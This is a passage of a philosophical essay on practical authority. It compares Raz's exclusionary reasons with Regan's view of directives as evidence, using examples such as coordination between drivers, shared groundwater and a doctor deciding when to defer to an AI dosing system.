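Kokešová's argument also requires the authority to know that people have reason to adopt the rule. She says it must know this, because everyone can see that others will probably adopt the rule too. That is plausible when the rule serves to coordinate people. But when the rule depends on expertise, the reason to adopt it varies from person to person, and a ministry may not know which citizens know more than it does.

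### When the rule seems to misfire

Rocchè borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer to explain why even good rules sometimes give the wrong result. A restaurant bans dogs because they often annoy its customers. The ban keeps out well-behaved dogs but not a pet bear. Someone who could judge perfectly whether each animal would annoy people would never do worse than by following the rule. The restaurant has reason to use the rule only because real people judge imperfectly and have other things to do.

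This is awkward for someone who follows a rule and becomes convinced that it is wrong in a particular case. If she follows it anyway, she does something she believes is a mistake, although she adopted the rule to make fewer mistakes. If she departs from it whenever she is convinced it is wrong, she relies on the same judgment she adopted the rule to avoid.

Raz has a version of this problem too. He left open whether a clearly mistaken directive still binds, and later explained that such a mistake might put the directive outside the authority's jurisdiction. Regan replies that people don't normally think mistakes affect jurisdiction in this way. If Raz's normal justification thesis ever makes a directive binding, it should also do so when the authority makes a clear mistake about the kind of case it usually decides better than the individual. Regan avoids this difficulty because he treats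 a directive that someone knows is mistaken as just a sign she knows is misleading.

Many mistakes are harder to recognise. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, calls a directive suspicious when it is troubling enough to make someone stop and think, but not obviously wrong. In one of his examples, a government has sensibly restricted travel between districts during a pandemic. A woman lives near the edge of her district, and someone she loves is ill a few streets away in the next district, without proper care. She isn't an expert on pandemics, but she knows something about her own situation that whoever drew the boundary did not.

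Quigley calls this accidental expertise. Raz can exempt a pharmacologist from the authority of drug laws because anyone can say in advance what pharmacologists know about, but accidental expertise has to be identified case by case. The woman would have to deliberate about the merits of crossing the boundary to find out whether she may act on them, and an exclusionary reason is supposed to make that deliberation unnecessary.

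Quigley therefore proposes replacing exclusionary reasons with habits of obedience. He uses "habit" to mean a trainable disposition that works automatically until something unusual interrupts it. Most commuters, for example, don't choose their route or search for roadworks each morning, but they take another road if they hear of any. After an interruption, a person considers everything relevant, with no reasons excluded.

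He illustrates the advantage with an office worker who has decided to stop considering whether to leave early, because thinking about it every day would take too much effort. One lunchtime, while chatting about this policy, the worker uses that day as an example and realises that it would be an excellent day to go home early. If his policy is an exclusionary reason, he has to stay, to save himself a deliberation he has already finished. Quigley rightly calls this bizarre.

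People apply both habits and indicator-rules without deliberating, and should keep them only as long as they get good results. But Regan's teacher changes his rule for all similar cases in future, whereas the commuter avoids the roadworks today and takes her usual route again next week. Regan's theory needs to allow for both changing a rule and making a one-time exception, since a rule can be worth keeping even if it is wrong in a particular case.

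The drawback of a habit is that nobody can write down its limits in advance. A person sets it aside only when something seems unusual, and what seems unusual isn't always what matters. A teacher who has just met an attractive student will easily believe that she is an exception. To counter bias, Quigley would require more confidence before disobeying, such as 75 percent instead of 51. This would help with ordinary overconfidence, but not with a teacher in love, who may well be 90 percent sure.

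A better test is whether the conviction comes from a fact that the rule didn't allow for and that somebody else could check. If so, it is a good reason to suspend the rule. A conviction that comes from looking again at the same facts is probably the kind of judgment the rule was there to replace. The student's age and plans pass this test, but the teacher should still revise his rule when he has nobody in mind, or ask a colleague to do it. Regan's example would be more convincing with this precaution.

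Even so, people may find such rules hard to follow. Rocchè compares obedience with what Derek Parfit calls blameless wrongdoing. Suppose a mother helps her own child when she could have done more good for a stranger. Under consequentialism, the theory that people should bring about the best outcome, she acts wrongly, but Parfit considers her blameless because she acts from a love that it would be wrong for her to lose. She feels little strain because she is doing what comes naturally. Someone who follows a legal rule, however, has to set aside her own sense of what is right, knowing that the rule is second best. Rocchè suggests that this makes rule-following mentally tiring, but he offers this as a hypothesis, without evidence. On Regan's view, people would face this strain whenever a rule merely seemed wrong to them, but they would not have to follow a rule that they had good grounds for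 knowing was wrong.

### A rule for the dose

The doctor who uses an AI system to check doses could adopt an indicator-rule like this:

- When the system recommends a dose, prescribe it without working the case out again.
- Apply this only to adult patients, and only to drugs for which the hospital has compared the system's recommendations with its doctors' and found the system's better. Do not apply it to pregnant patients or to doses above the usual maximum.
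- Suspend the rule for a patient if the recommendation uses somebody else's data, if the patient has mentioned something important that is missing from her records, or if the pharmacist objects. Then work out the dose, treating the recommendation as one piece of evidence.
- Do not suspend it merely because the same records suggest a different dose to you.
- Review the rule with the pharmacist every three months, and whenever the hospital installs a new version of the system.

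The fourth instruction matters most in the original case, where the doctor has read the same records as the system and sees no reason to halve the dose. If disagreeing with the output were enough to suspend the rule, she would follow the rule only when she already agreed, so it would never improve her decisions.

The third instruction depends on what the doctor can see. If the output is just "halve the dose", she can't tell that it is based on another patient's blood test. If it also shows the name and date on the test, she can check them in a few seconds, which is much quicker than working out the dose. So she has a stronger reason to adopt the rule for a system that shows its data. At each review, she should also work out a few doses by hand, in case she is getting worse at spotting errors.

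The rule will still fail sometimes. Suppose the laboratory puts the patient's name on somebody else's blood sample. Everything the doctor can check looks right, so she halves the dose, and the patient gets too little of the drug. She was not reckless, because she followed a good rule and had no sign of the error. When she next reviews the rule, she should count this case against it.

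## Raz's argument that a legitimate directive replaces other reasons

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued against two positions like Regan's. The doctor who follows a good rule about doses already behaves much as Raz would want, so Raz has to show that an account of directives as evidence leaves something out even when it leads people to act well.

### Two rivals that Raz rejected

The book's second chapter discusses what Raz calls the recognitional conception of authority. On this conception, a directive gives people a reason to believe that they have reason to act as directed, but it never supplies a reason for action itself. This is nearly Regan's view. Raz objects that the recognitional conception leaves out much of what practical authorities are for, above all coordination, where an authority's directive seems to settle a question that was open until then.

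Raz's theory seems to imply the no-difference thesis, which he discusses in the next chapter. This thesis holds that an authority's directives make no difference to what people ought to do. Raz's dependence thesis requires an authority to base its directives on the reasons people already have, and an authority that did this perfectly would tell them to do what they ought to do anyway.

Raz rejects the inference that directives make no difference. A directive can make a difference by starting a convention that people then have reason to follow. It can also make a difference when the authority gets the reasons wrong. The dependence thesis concerns how authorities should decide, and Raz denies that a directive binds only if the authority has decided correctly. If people had to check each directive against the merits before treating it as binding, they would be relying on their own judgment,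 which the authority was meant to replace.

Regan can accept the point about conventions, since he agrees that directives sometimes matter because of what they cause. But he holds that a mistaken directive, apart from its effects, changes nothing about what a person ought to do. To answer him, Raz needs to show why a directive should replace the reasons it is based on, and he gives two arguments.

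### Counting the same reasons twice

Suppose the arbitrator in the dispute over evening music rules that it must stop at ten. She reached this ruling by weighing one neighbour's need for sleep against the other's need to practise. If the musician now weighs his need to practise against the ruling, he counts that need twice. His neighbour makes the same mistake if she adds her need for sleep to the ruling and concludes that the case for silence is stronger than the arbitrator thought.

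Raz concludes that the people bound by the ruling cannot rely on both the ruling and the reasons behind it, so he argues that the ruling should replace those reasons. Reasons other than those still count. For example, if the building catches fire at eleven, the musician may make noise to wake people up.

Perry, who thinks directives can change the weight of reasons without excluding them, finds this ground for exclusion odd. Regan reports that Perry contrasts directives with promises, which Raz also treats as exclusionary. A directive excludes other reasons because it represents them, whereas a promise makes certain reasons irrelevant without representing any. Perry asks whether reasons with such different grounds are likely to work in the same way in deliberation, and Regan thinks this is a good question.

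The contrast helps Regan, because evidence also represents other things. Suppose a patient's hospital notes record a fever based only on a thermometer reading. A nurse who treats the reading and the entry as two signs of fever is counting twice, like the musician. But nobody would conclude that the entry is itself a new reason to treat the patient.

The danger of double counting doesn't show whether people should drop the directive or their own assessment of the reasons. Someone who knew all the reasons and could weigh them accurately might just as well ignore the directive. To explain why the person's own assessment should give way, Raz compares how often people and authorities get things wrong.

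### Overruling a better judge

Suppose a mushroom picker has a guide who is better than she is at telling which mushrooms are safe to eat. She knows this, but she treats his word as a strong consideration, not a replacement for her own view. She judges each mushroom before she asks him. When he disagrees, she gives his view some extra weight, which is sometimes enough to change her mind.

When she gives way to her guide, she will be wrong only as often as he is. Raz argues that when she still overrules him, she will be wrong as often as before, which is more often than he is. So she gets the full benefit of his guidance only if his judgment replaces hers whenever they disagree.

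The argument assumes that she has no other evidence. If she has picked one particular species since childhood, Raz can say that the guide has no authority over her about that species. The case is harder if she can't list the kinds of exceptions in advance and can recognize them only by her unusual confidence. If she is usually right when she feels that sure, she will do better by sometimes overruling the guide than by always deferring to him.

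Even where the assumption holds, the argument is about how often people make mistakes, and it applies to a guide who gives no orders. It therefore supports pre-emption but not practical authority. Regan can accept the whole argument as a reason for the picker to adopt an indicator-rule of eating only what the guide says is safe.

In "The Problem of Authority", Raz places the argument in a wider account of reasoning, on which people have rational capacities so that they can conform to the reasons that apply to them. Deciding for oneself is only one way to do that. Someone who follows an authority because she sees that she will do better that way is still using her reason. Raz also adds an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself, so a matchmaker with an excellent record would not gain authority over whom her clients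 marry. This account answers Wolff's worry about autonomy quite well, but it doesn't bear on Regan's objection, since a person could use her reason in the same way by following good evidence.

### What a directive excludes

Raz says people should not act on the excluded reasons, but his readers have often taken him to mean that people should not think about them either. Even Craig (2009), who defends him in *Raz and His Critics*, says that exclusionary reasons bar a person from considering certain reasons.

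In *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, Hatzistavrou (2012) distinguishes three models of what an exclusionary reason forbids. On the motivational model, which Raz endorses, a person should not act on the excluded reasons. On the consideration model, which some critics attribute to Raz, she should not think about them or use them in further decisions. Hatzistavrou adds a reconsideration model, on which she should not reopen the question in order to change her answer.

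He illustrates the models with a decision to spend a holiday in Santorini when he could have gone to Chalkidiki. The consideration model would require him to stop thinking about the sandy beaches of Chalkidiki, which seems excessive. On the reconsideration model, he may think about the beaches as much as he likes. He may even go through the arguments for both places, since he is reconsidering only if he is willing to change his plans in response to them.

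Hatzistavrou finds support for this model in Raz's own account of decisions. Raz describes someone who has decided as refusing to look for more information and arguments, or to listen when other people suggest them, which goes further than refusing to act on them.

Hatzistavrou thinks Raz's theory needs the motivational model as well, because people sometimes act without deliberating. A man with a rule against smoking may light a cigarette on a sudden urge, without reconsidering the rule.

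In *The deliberative and epistemic dimension of legitimate authoritative directives*, Hatzistavrou applies both models to commands. When the Spartan king Leonidas orders his soldiers to hold the pass at Thermopylae, they may still feel how sweet life is, as long as they don't act on that feeling. They should not reconsider whether to hold the pass.

But the ban on reopening questions is only a default. People must reconsider a decision when a change in circumstances prevents them from carrying it out, and may have good reason to review decisions from time to time. They may also ask what a rule covers without asking whether to keep it. Someone who has given up cigars, for example, may wonder whether cigarillos count.

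This version of Raz's view is attractive because it lets a doctor work out a dose for practice while still prescribing what the system recommends. But it also brings Raz close to Regan. The teacher in Regan's example similarly keeps his rule about students without looking for reasons to revise it.

Hatzistavrou would say that a difference remains, because he thinks a valid decision is itself a reason not to reconsider. People need to stop deliberating at some point and commit, and he finds it hard to see why a decision that meets this need wouldn't be such a reason. But a lock meets a need for security, and that need is enough to explain why people keep the door locked, so the lock isn't a further reason. Moore explains decisions in a similar way. People may stick to a decision because they could judge better when they made it, as Ulysses could before he reached the Sirens. They may also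 stick to it because they would lose more than they gained by deciding again, or because others have relied on it.

### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

If directives bind even when they are mistaken, people need to know whether this is true of every mistake. In Raz's example, someone adds about thirty numbers, exactly one of which contains a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number. The answer is clearly wrong, although it may be off by less than one. Another answer might be off by several thousand and still look plausible until someone redoes the addition.

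So a small mistake can be clear while a great one is hidden. This matters to Raz because people can spot a clear mistake without repeating the authority's work. Authorities could therefore still save people the trouble of weighing reasons if clearly mistaken directives didn't bind, but if greatly mistaken ones didn't bind, people would have to weigh all the reasons again to find out whether they were bound. Raz therefore denies that hidden great mistakes generally cancel a directive's force, but he declines to say whether clear mistakes do.

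Regan thinks Raz's hesitation about clearly mistaken directives counts against Raz's own view. If directives were intrinsic reasons, Raz should have been sure that even clearly mistaken ones bind. His doubt makes more sense on the evidential view.

In "Facing Up", Raz answered that he had been unsure about jurisdiction. Regan concedes that this would justify the doubt, since a directive outside an authority's jurisdiction is not an intrinsic reason. But he says that even a clear mistake does not affect jurisdiction. People who think a judge has badly misread a contract usually say that she got the case wrong, not that she had no jurisdiction to decide it.

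Raz's normal justification thesis gives him a better defence of an exception for clear mistakes than an appeal to how people use the word "jurisdiction". Under the thesis, people should follow an authority in whichever way would help them most. They would probably do better by following all its directives except the clearly mistaken ones than by following every directive. An exception also doesn't show that directives are only evidence. Many people think that promises matter in themselves, even though a promise obtained by fraud doesn't bind.

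Fraud, however, cancels a promise because of how one person obtained it from another. A clear mistake would cancel a directive because people can see that the directive is a bad guide to their other reasons, and evidence loses its force for the same reason. Raz can fit this exception for clear mistakes into his theory, but it follows from Regan's without any adjustment. This gives Regan a modest advantage, though not a decisive one, because Raz never committed himself to the exception.

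Gur (2018), in *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons*, raises a harder case for Raz, a directive that is both gravely and obviously wrong. Even a competent and well-informed authority will sometimes order something so immoral that people must refuse, and nobody can describe all such cases in advance. Gur argues that if Raz set a general limit on legitimate authority, or on which reasons its directives exclude, people could apply that limit only by weighing the reasons for and against complying. Quigley makes a similar argument about accidental expertise.

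Raz can partly answer Gur's objection with his example of the long sum. A soldier ordered to shoot prisoners can see that the order is wrong without weighing anything. The objection is stronger in less extreme cases. If an official orders a hospital to evacuate during a flood, and the journey might kill two frail patients, the staff cannot tell whether the order is gravely wrong without comparing the risk of moving those patients with the risk of leaving everyone in place.

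### The attack on exclusionary reasons

These disputes assume that the concept of an exclusionary reason makes sense. Moore doubts that a single concept could explain promises, consent, decisions, oaths, expert advice, umpires' rulings and laws, as Raz wanted it to. People commonly think that promises and commands change what someone ought to do. But advice, as in Moore's picnic example, leaves the recipient's reasons for action unchanged, so Moore argues that it can't exclude any of them. If advice gives an exclusionary reason at all, "exclusionary reason" must mean something different in that case.

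This weakens the argument about overruling a better judge, which works best for experts like the mushroom guide. Even if the argument shows that the guide's advice should replace the picker's judgment, it doesn't follow that a command excludes reasons in the sense Raz needs.

Moore also has an older objection, which Hatzistavrou discusses. If people ought not to act for certain reasons, they must be able to choose which reasons they act for, which is doubtful. A frightened soldier can't decide not to feel the pull of his fear. Hatzistavrou's reading of the motivational model helps because it requires only that fear not make the soldier run, and he can meet that requirement by staying where he is. But then he does everything the exclusionary reason requires just by obeying the order to stay, so it is unclear what the exclusionary reason adds.

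Himma bases his whole case on this last doubt. He argues that every reason to act gets its force from something people care about, or should care about, and that the three basic sources are morality, self-interest, and art or beauty. An exclusionary reason must also draw on one of these, and in Ann's investment case that is presumably self-interest. Like Hurd, Himma thinks the balance of ordinary reasons can explain Ann's refusal, though he grants that the concept of an exclusionary reason may be coherent.

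Himma also relies on Raz's admission that ordinary language doesn't mark second-order reasons in any straightforward way. He argues that if rational people rarely use such reasons, the norms of good reasoning can hardly require them. This argument is less convincing, because people often say "it isn't up to me" or "I've already decided" to refuse to weigh the merits, even though they have no technical term for doing so.

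The best defence of exclusionary reasons starts from a contrast that Moore himself finds illuminating. Raz held that threats and requests create new reasons but do not exclude existing ones. A mugger's threat may give his victim a far weightier reason than any parking regulation does, but she is still free to weigh it against the value of what is in her bag. A parking regulation is meant to settle where she may park, even though very little depends on it. If reasons differed only in weight, a trivial rule could give only a trivial reason, whereas exclusion explains how such a rule could still be binding.

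Gur rejects pre-emption but supplies another part of its defence. He draws on psychological research showing that people overrate themselves, favour their own interests, give too much weight to vivid examples and near-term rewards, and overlook their own biases. If people weighed each law as one more reason among others, these biases would distort the weighing, and the law would often fail to guide them. Gur proposes a settled law-abiding attitude, which falls between weighing a directive against other reasons and letting it replace them.

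The argument from bias shows that people should often keep their own assessment out of a decision, which Regan accepts. The contrast with threats shows what someone who issues a command claims to do. Neither argument shows that a command creates a reason of its own. Regan could say that whoever issued the parking regulation claims that it binds drivers, and that this claim is false, although drivers would usually be wise to follow the regulation. Someone who thinks that drivers owe it to one another to comply won't be satisfied with this answer, but Raz's two arguments for pre-emption don't show that drivers owe each other this.

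### When both sides recommend the same conduct

Regan and Raz will rarely give different advice once Regan has indicator-rules and Raz has an exception for clear mistakes. They might still differ, with little at stake, over a directive that is no evidence of which option is better. Suppose a physiotherapist tells a patient to do her exercises in the morning, and both of them know that the evening would be just as good. Regan would see no reason to prefer the morning, unless the patient is likely to forget later. Raz tests an authority over a range of cases, so he can say that this instruction also binds her if following the whole programme serves her best.

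The difference between Raz and Regan matters more when a hidden mistake does harm. Suppose a nurse follows a protocol that contains an error she could not have noticed, and a patient is injured. Raz and Regan would both have told her to follow it. Raz holds that the protocol gave her a real reason to do what she did, so she can cite it as part of a justification, while Regan holds that it gives her only an excuse, like the doctor who relied on a mistaken AI output.

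## Whether evidence can explain coordination and obligation

Raz's side asks what an order could be evidence of when its purpose is coordination. A guide who calls a mushroom safe is right or wrong about the mushroom, but a government that orders drivers to keep left doesn't seem to be right or wrong about anything, since the left was no better than the right before the order. A second objection is that disobeying a legitimate order is wrong, whereas ignoring good evidence is only foolish. Regan has a good answer to the first objection and a partial answer to the second.

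### Choosing a side of the road

Suppose two drivers are approaching each other on a road that has no rule about which side to use. Neither cares which one she uses, as long as they pass safely. A safe pass is worth 1 to each of them, and a crash is worth 0. Each cell of this table lists the first driver's payoff first.

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
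| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Either side of the road will do, as long as both drivers choose the same one. Let p be the probability the first driver assigns to the other keeping left. Her expected payoff is p if she keeps left and 1 − p if she keeps right, so she should keep left if p is more than one half. With no evidence about what the other driver will do, she sets p at one half and might as well toss a coin. If both drivers do that, they will crash half the time.

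Now the government announces on the radio that everyone must keep left. The announcement changes none of the numbers in the table, but it changes p. Each driver knows that the other has probably heard it. Each can see that the other will now most likely keep left, and expects the other to see this too. If the first driver raises p to 0.95, her expected payoff is 0.95 for keeping left and 0.05 for keeping right.

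In Regan's terms, the directive has made the left salient, meaning it stands out as the option people expect one another to choose. Regan grants that a directive of this kind "may be more than a mere indicator of other facts", but he thinks it matters only because it causes those facts. The driver's intrinsic reason for keeping left is that the other driver will probably do so too, and that they will collide if she doesn't.

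Two variations on the example support Regan. Suppose the government never issued the order, but a false rumour convinced everybody that it had. Drivers would have the same reason to keep left. Or suppose the government did issue the order, but everyone went on keeping right out of habit. A driver who obeyed would cause a crash. Raz comes close to agreeing about the second case. According to Regan, Raz accepts that if a government tries to set up a coordinating practice and it doesn't catch on, people may ignore it.

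Drivers can expect others to follow the order without thinking that people have a duty to obey it, and in *Law's Halo* Regan calls it a mistake to suppose otherwise. As the table shows, a driver who believes in no such duty will still keep left once she expects others to, and other drivers can predict this about her. A film star's suggestion could have the same effect if everybody heard it and knew that everybody else had. Governments coordinate drivers more reliably because people are used to looking to them for rules.

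Regan can explain coordination, but only by conceding that practical authority doesn't reduce entirely to expertise. The official who picks the left side of the road need not know anything about roads that drivers don't. Her power to guide them is a power to create expectations, not the theoretical authority of an expert. The evidential view is therefore defensible only because it makes an exception for a directive's causal effects. Raz's account of political authority fits this exception well. Star and Delmas quote his view that a political authority probably can't be legitimate unless it has actual power over people, largely because its justification depends on its ability to solve coordination problems like this one.

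### Recognising that there is a problem

The two drivers can see each other, and both know what a crash would mean. People in larger groups often don't know the equivalent facts. Game theorists normally say that people face a coordination problem only if everyone involved knows the situation, wants to coordinate, and knows that the same is true of the others. People must therefore identify one another before they can coordinate, and each must know that the others have done so. Raz pointed out in "Facing Up" that this is itself a coordination problem. He suggested that helping people to recognise such problems is a central part of what governments do.

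Suppose twenty farms pump water from the same underground source, and its level is falling. Each farmer notices that his well is low and blames the dry summer. Even a farmer who works out the real cause doesn't know who else is pumping, whether they have noticed, or whether they would cut back if he did. Then a ministry publicly orders all twenty to pump a tenth less. Each farmer learns from the order that they share a problem and that the others now know it too.

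Regan says that Raz is "absolutely right" about this function of government. He had met the same difficulty in his 1980 book on utilitarianism and cooperation, where it alone caused what he calls the "repellent complexity" of his procedure for cooperating. He concedes that this function complicates a full description of what governments do, but denies that it turns an authority's utterances into intrinsic reasons.

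The example of the farms supports this denial. The ministry tells the farmers something that was already true about their water, as any expert could. It also does so publicly, which matters because the farmers then learn something about one another. Neither contribution requires the order to be a reason in itself.

The figure of a tenth is harder for Regan to explain. Raz groups coordination with the task of making vague boundaries definite, as McBride (2011) notes in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. If any cut between 8 and 12 percent would have been reasonable, the ministry's choice of ten is no evidence that nine is too little. Regan can say that the figure matters when the other farmers plan around it. But if one farmer's neighbours would never notice whether he cut nine percent or ten, he has no reason on Regan's view to prefer ten. Raz can say that the farmer does have a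 reason, because the ministry has settled the question. Many people would agree with Raz, probably because they suspect the farmer of taking advantage of everyone who cuts the full tenth.

### When people would rather not cooperate

Salience is enough for the two drivers because they want the same thing. Raz also expects authorities to help people out of prisoner's dilemmas, in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if none do.

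Suppose two of the farmers share a drainage ditch. A day's work on it brings a loss of 3 to the farmer who does it and a benefit of 2 to each of them. If both work, each ends up with 1. If neither works, each gets 0. If only one works, he loses 1 and the other gains 2. An order that both must work on Saturday makes Saturday salient, but a selfish farmer still does better by staying home.

The order could come with a fine. Any fine above 1 would make working the better choice for each farmer, and a fine is a causal effect of the kind Regan allows for. If the farmers instead care about each other as much as about themselves, each already has a reason to work, because a day's work costs 3 and brings 4 in total. The order is then useful only for setting the day.

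The remaining case is the selfish farmer who knows he can avoid the fine. In *Authority of Law*, John Finnis bases a moral obligation to obey the law on fairness and on law's role in securing cooperation. He thinks Raz's denial of such an obligation is weak because Raz admits that everyone has moral reason to cooperate in pursuing certain social goals.

Regan could agree that the farmer treats his neighbour unfairly if he stays at home and enjoys the dry field. But the unfairness comes from what the neighbour has done for him, and it would be the same if the two had fallen into the habit of working on Saturdays without being ordered to. Fairness doesn't give the driver at a red light in the desert a reason to stop, since he takes advantage of nobody. An argument from fairness can therefore support many particular duties to do what the law requires, but it doesn't establish a general duty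 to obey.

### Duties that advice does not create

When someone ignores a friend's advice to take an umbrella, she may get wet and feel silly. But she hasn't broken a duty or wronged her friend, and he has no standing to demand an apology. If none of her reasons for taking the umbrella was already a duty, the advice doesn't turn any of them into one.

However, people are sometimes obliged to follow advice. In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, Owens gives the example of a patient who owes it to her family to stay healthy, or who has promised her insurance company to follow her doctor's advice. The doctor did not create either obligation by intending to bind her. Similarly, if a doctor carelessly ignores an AI system's output "halve the dose" and harms her patient, she wrongs the patient because she already owed the patient a duty of care. This is true whether or not an AI system could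 ever hold her to account.

Regan's driver in traffic has a duty to stop at a red light because the law has led other people to expect it. One explanation is that their reliance creates the duty. Hurd explains promises in the same way. She thinks a promise is a prediction of what the promisor will do, and that it gives him a new reason to do it only when others rely on the prediction and would suffer if he didn't. The strength of that reason depends on how much harm he would cause.

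But reliance alone can't be enough to create an obligation. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, mentions the neighbours who may have planned their day around Immanuel Kant's regular walk. Kant could have upset their plans by staying at home, but he would hardly have wronged them.

Regan can explain the driver's duty without claiming that reliance creates it. Drivers already have a duty not to endanger one another, and the law changes which ways of driving are dangerous by changing what people expect. In Enoch's terms, the law triggers this existing duty. Someone who runs a red light in traffic wrongs the people he endangers, and they are entitled to complain.

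Regan can therefore explain many of the duties that people subject to the law owe to neighbours, patients and other drivers. His view leaves out any further duty to obey the authority itself, which Stephen Darwall thinks is central to practical authority.

### Darwall's financial expert

Darwall argues that practical authority rests on accountability. If you have authority over someone, that person must answer to you for disobeying. In an example that Star and Delmas report, someone has his foot on top of yours. You have the standing to demand that he move it. Anyone else does too, though in a different way, as a representative of the moral community. Darwall calls the person's reason for moving his foot second-personal because it depends on somebody's standing to address the demand to him.

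Darwall holds that authority, valid demands, second-personal reasons and accountability to someone can be explained only in terms of one another, and that facts about what would be useful can never establish any of them. Even if John Stuart Mill was right that protecting certain rights would do the most good, this wouldn't show that people have those rights.

This is very close to Regan's charge that Raz's argument about consent is circular. But Darwall, unlike Regan, then looks for the source of a directive's binding force in people's relations to one another.

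Darwall uses the example of a financial expert to argue that knowing better doesn't give anyone this standing. As McBride quotes it, Darwall has self-interested reasons to save for his retirement, apart from any duty to support himself or others. Suppose he would act on those reasons better if he treated an expert as entitled to give him investment instructions, not just advice. Under Raz's normal justification thesis, she then seems to have authority over him. But she has no right to his obedience, and he wouldn't wrong her by putting his money elsewhere.

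Darwall aims his example of the expert at Raz, who himself says that anyone exercising authority invokes a duty to obey. Regan can accept what Darwall says about the case, since on Regan's view the expert has only theoretical authority. Darwall's explanation of the case is more of a threat to Regan, because if a duty to obey depends on someone's standing to hold others to account, no amount of evidence can create that duty.

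Raz agreed in 2010 that the expert has no practical authority, but replied that she doesn't satisfy his own thesis either. Darwall should believe her when she says which pension fund is best. Once he does, he knows as well as she does which fund to choose, so he gains nothing by also treating her as an authority. McBride adds that on Raz's view Darwall must be able to know that she is the better judge, since otherwise he couldn't acquire her knowledge by listening to her. The same reasoning applies each time she recommends another fund.

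Raz makes an exception for coordination and vague boundaries. McBride doesn't explain why, but the reason is probably that driving on the left isn't correct until somebody chooses it. A legislator who announces the choice isn't reporting an opinion she already held about which side was better.

This reply concedes a great deal to Regan. If Raz is right about the pension fund, an expert's superior knowledge doesn't give her practical authority over anyone who can simply believe her. But then it is unclear why drug laws should have such authority over everybody except pharmacologists. Raz can still rely on coordination and vague boundaries, but Regan can explain most of those cases by the directives' effects. Star and Delmas notice a related difficulty. If, on Raz's view, people need to know very little about an authority for it to bind them, it is implausible that they are bound at all. If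 they need to know a lot, the authority may be no more than an expert.

They nevertheless side with Raz against Darwall, mainly because of similar examples. Darwall imagines an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. He says the clock has no authority, even if the owner would benefit from treating its order as binding, and that a person hired to do the same job would have none either. Star and Delmas answer with a life coach whose client wants more discipline. If the client stays in bed after the coach orders him up at seven, others can criticise him as imprudent, even if they wouldn't blame him morally. Star and Delmas think this is enough for the coach to have practical authority.

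They suspect that people resist such examples because nobody normally knows what is best for another adult. If a teacher did know what was best for her student, and he had good grounds for believing that she did, they think it would seem natural to call her a practical authority. They even allow that an alarm clock might be one.

Star and Delmas successfully defend Raz's thesis only by separating authority from blame. This leaves a kind of authority that a clock could have and that nobody could be blamed for ignoring. It is hard to distinguish from what Regan already accepts, which is that the client has good reason to get up at seven and the coach's order is a reliable sign of it.

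Adams illustrates what is missing with the example of a stranger who walks up to a smoker in the street and says, "Stop smoking!" The smoker may have excellent reasons to stop, but he is likely to ask the stranger who she thinks she is. According to Adams, it is often rational to defer to people who have no standing to demand it. Regan can explain the smoker's annoyance, since the stranger claims a standing she lacks.

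Regan has more trouble with people who seem to have this standing. Adams contrasts a colleague who asks an employee to come to a meeting with a boss who orders her to. She may decline her colleague's request if she is too busy, but the boss's order obliges her to attend. Regan's best reply is that she agreed to follow such orders when she took the job. He allows that promises often create obligations, so he can accept that this one binds her, but he then needs an account of promises that doesn't treat them as evidence. Most citizens have made no such agreement with the state, so Regan has to accept that they owe it no general duty of obedience, as he had already concluded in *Law's Halo*.

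### Who answers for an act of obedience

Owens thinks obedience raises a problem separate from whether people do what they have most reason to do. Raz explains why someone might sensibly let another person decide for her. But people also let others decide when they grant a friend's request or take a doctor's advice, and neither offends them as an order might. Even a boss who is entitled to give orders will often ask instead, to avoid souring relations.

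Owens thinks orders are distinctive because they move responsibility from one person to another. When an army officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car, the soldier can refer the owner's complaints to the officer, and if the army turns out not to need the car, the soldier isn't to blame. By contrast, when Tom asks his friend James to help him move house, loyalty may oblige James to go, but he still has to answer to his family if they are annoyed that he has left them for the day.

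The soldier remains responsible for checking that the order comes from the right person and is within the officer's powers, and for how he carries it out. He can't excuse an atrocity by saying he was obeying orders. Within these limits, Owens thinks the officer takes over all responsibility for the confiscation. Owens understands acting freely as being answerable for what one does, so he concludes that even a wise order takes away some of the soldier's liberty.

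Regan's view doesn't allow responsibility to transfer completely from the person who follows a directive to the person who issued it. Someone who follows a directive as evidence has judged that the evidence is good enough, and she is responsible for that judgment. The person who issued the directive is responsible for any carelessness in issuing it. They share responsibility, as a patient and her doctor do.

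Regan could try to explain why responsibility only appears to transfer. The soldier usually cannot know how many cars the army needs, so he has a good excuse. It also makes sense for the army to send complaints to whoever made the decision. Owens rejects such explanations because he thinks a valid order shifts responsibility without giving the soldier an excuse or a justification.

The two accounts differ if the soldier knows that the army has plenty of cars. On Owens's account, he can still pass all the blame for the confiscation to the officer, provided the order was valid. On Regan's account, he needs another reason to obey, such as the importance of discipline or the punishment he would face. Regan's account seems better here, because the owner could fairly ask the soldier why he didn't speak up.

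Owens expects some readers to doubt that anyone can shift blame just by saying so, since blame seems to depend on what a person knew and why he acted. He replies that if commands can change people's duties, it shouldn't be very surprising that they can also change who is to blame. That won't persuade Regan, who denies that commands create duties in this way. Regan must accept that people can't hand over all responsibility for their actions by obeying, but that is reasonable.

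### Regret after justified deference

A person may be right to follow a directive and still feel that she has failed someone. Philosophers call what is left over in such cases a moral remainder. Bernard Williams argued in the 1960s that when two moral demands conflict, the one a person doesn't meet can keep its force. Her regret may then be rational, even if she made the right choice.

Suppose a housing officer works under a fair rule that each empty flat goes to whoever has waited longest. She gives one to a single man, turns away a family who need it more, and regrets it. Both Raz and Regan can explain her regret, though it may seem to conflict with the idea that authority is legitimate because it helps people do what they have reason to do. On Raz's theory, the rule may stop her from acting on the family's need, but the need still exists. On Regan's, the need is an intrinsic reason, and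 it still matters even if she had better reasons to follow the rule.

Suppose she broke the rule and gave the flat to the family, and this was the better choice overall. Regan would find it harder to explain what she might regret. He can point to the man who had counted on getting the flat, and to other applicants who may lose confidence in the list. But if nobody had relied on the rule, he would have to say she had nothing to regret. Someone who believes in practical authority could say she had still broken a duty to follow the rule, although she was right to break it.

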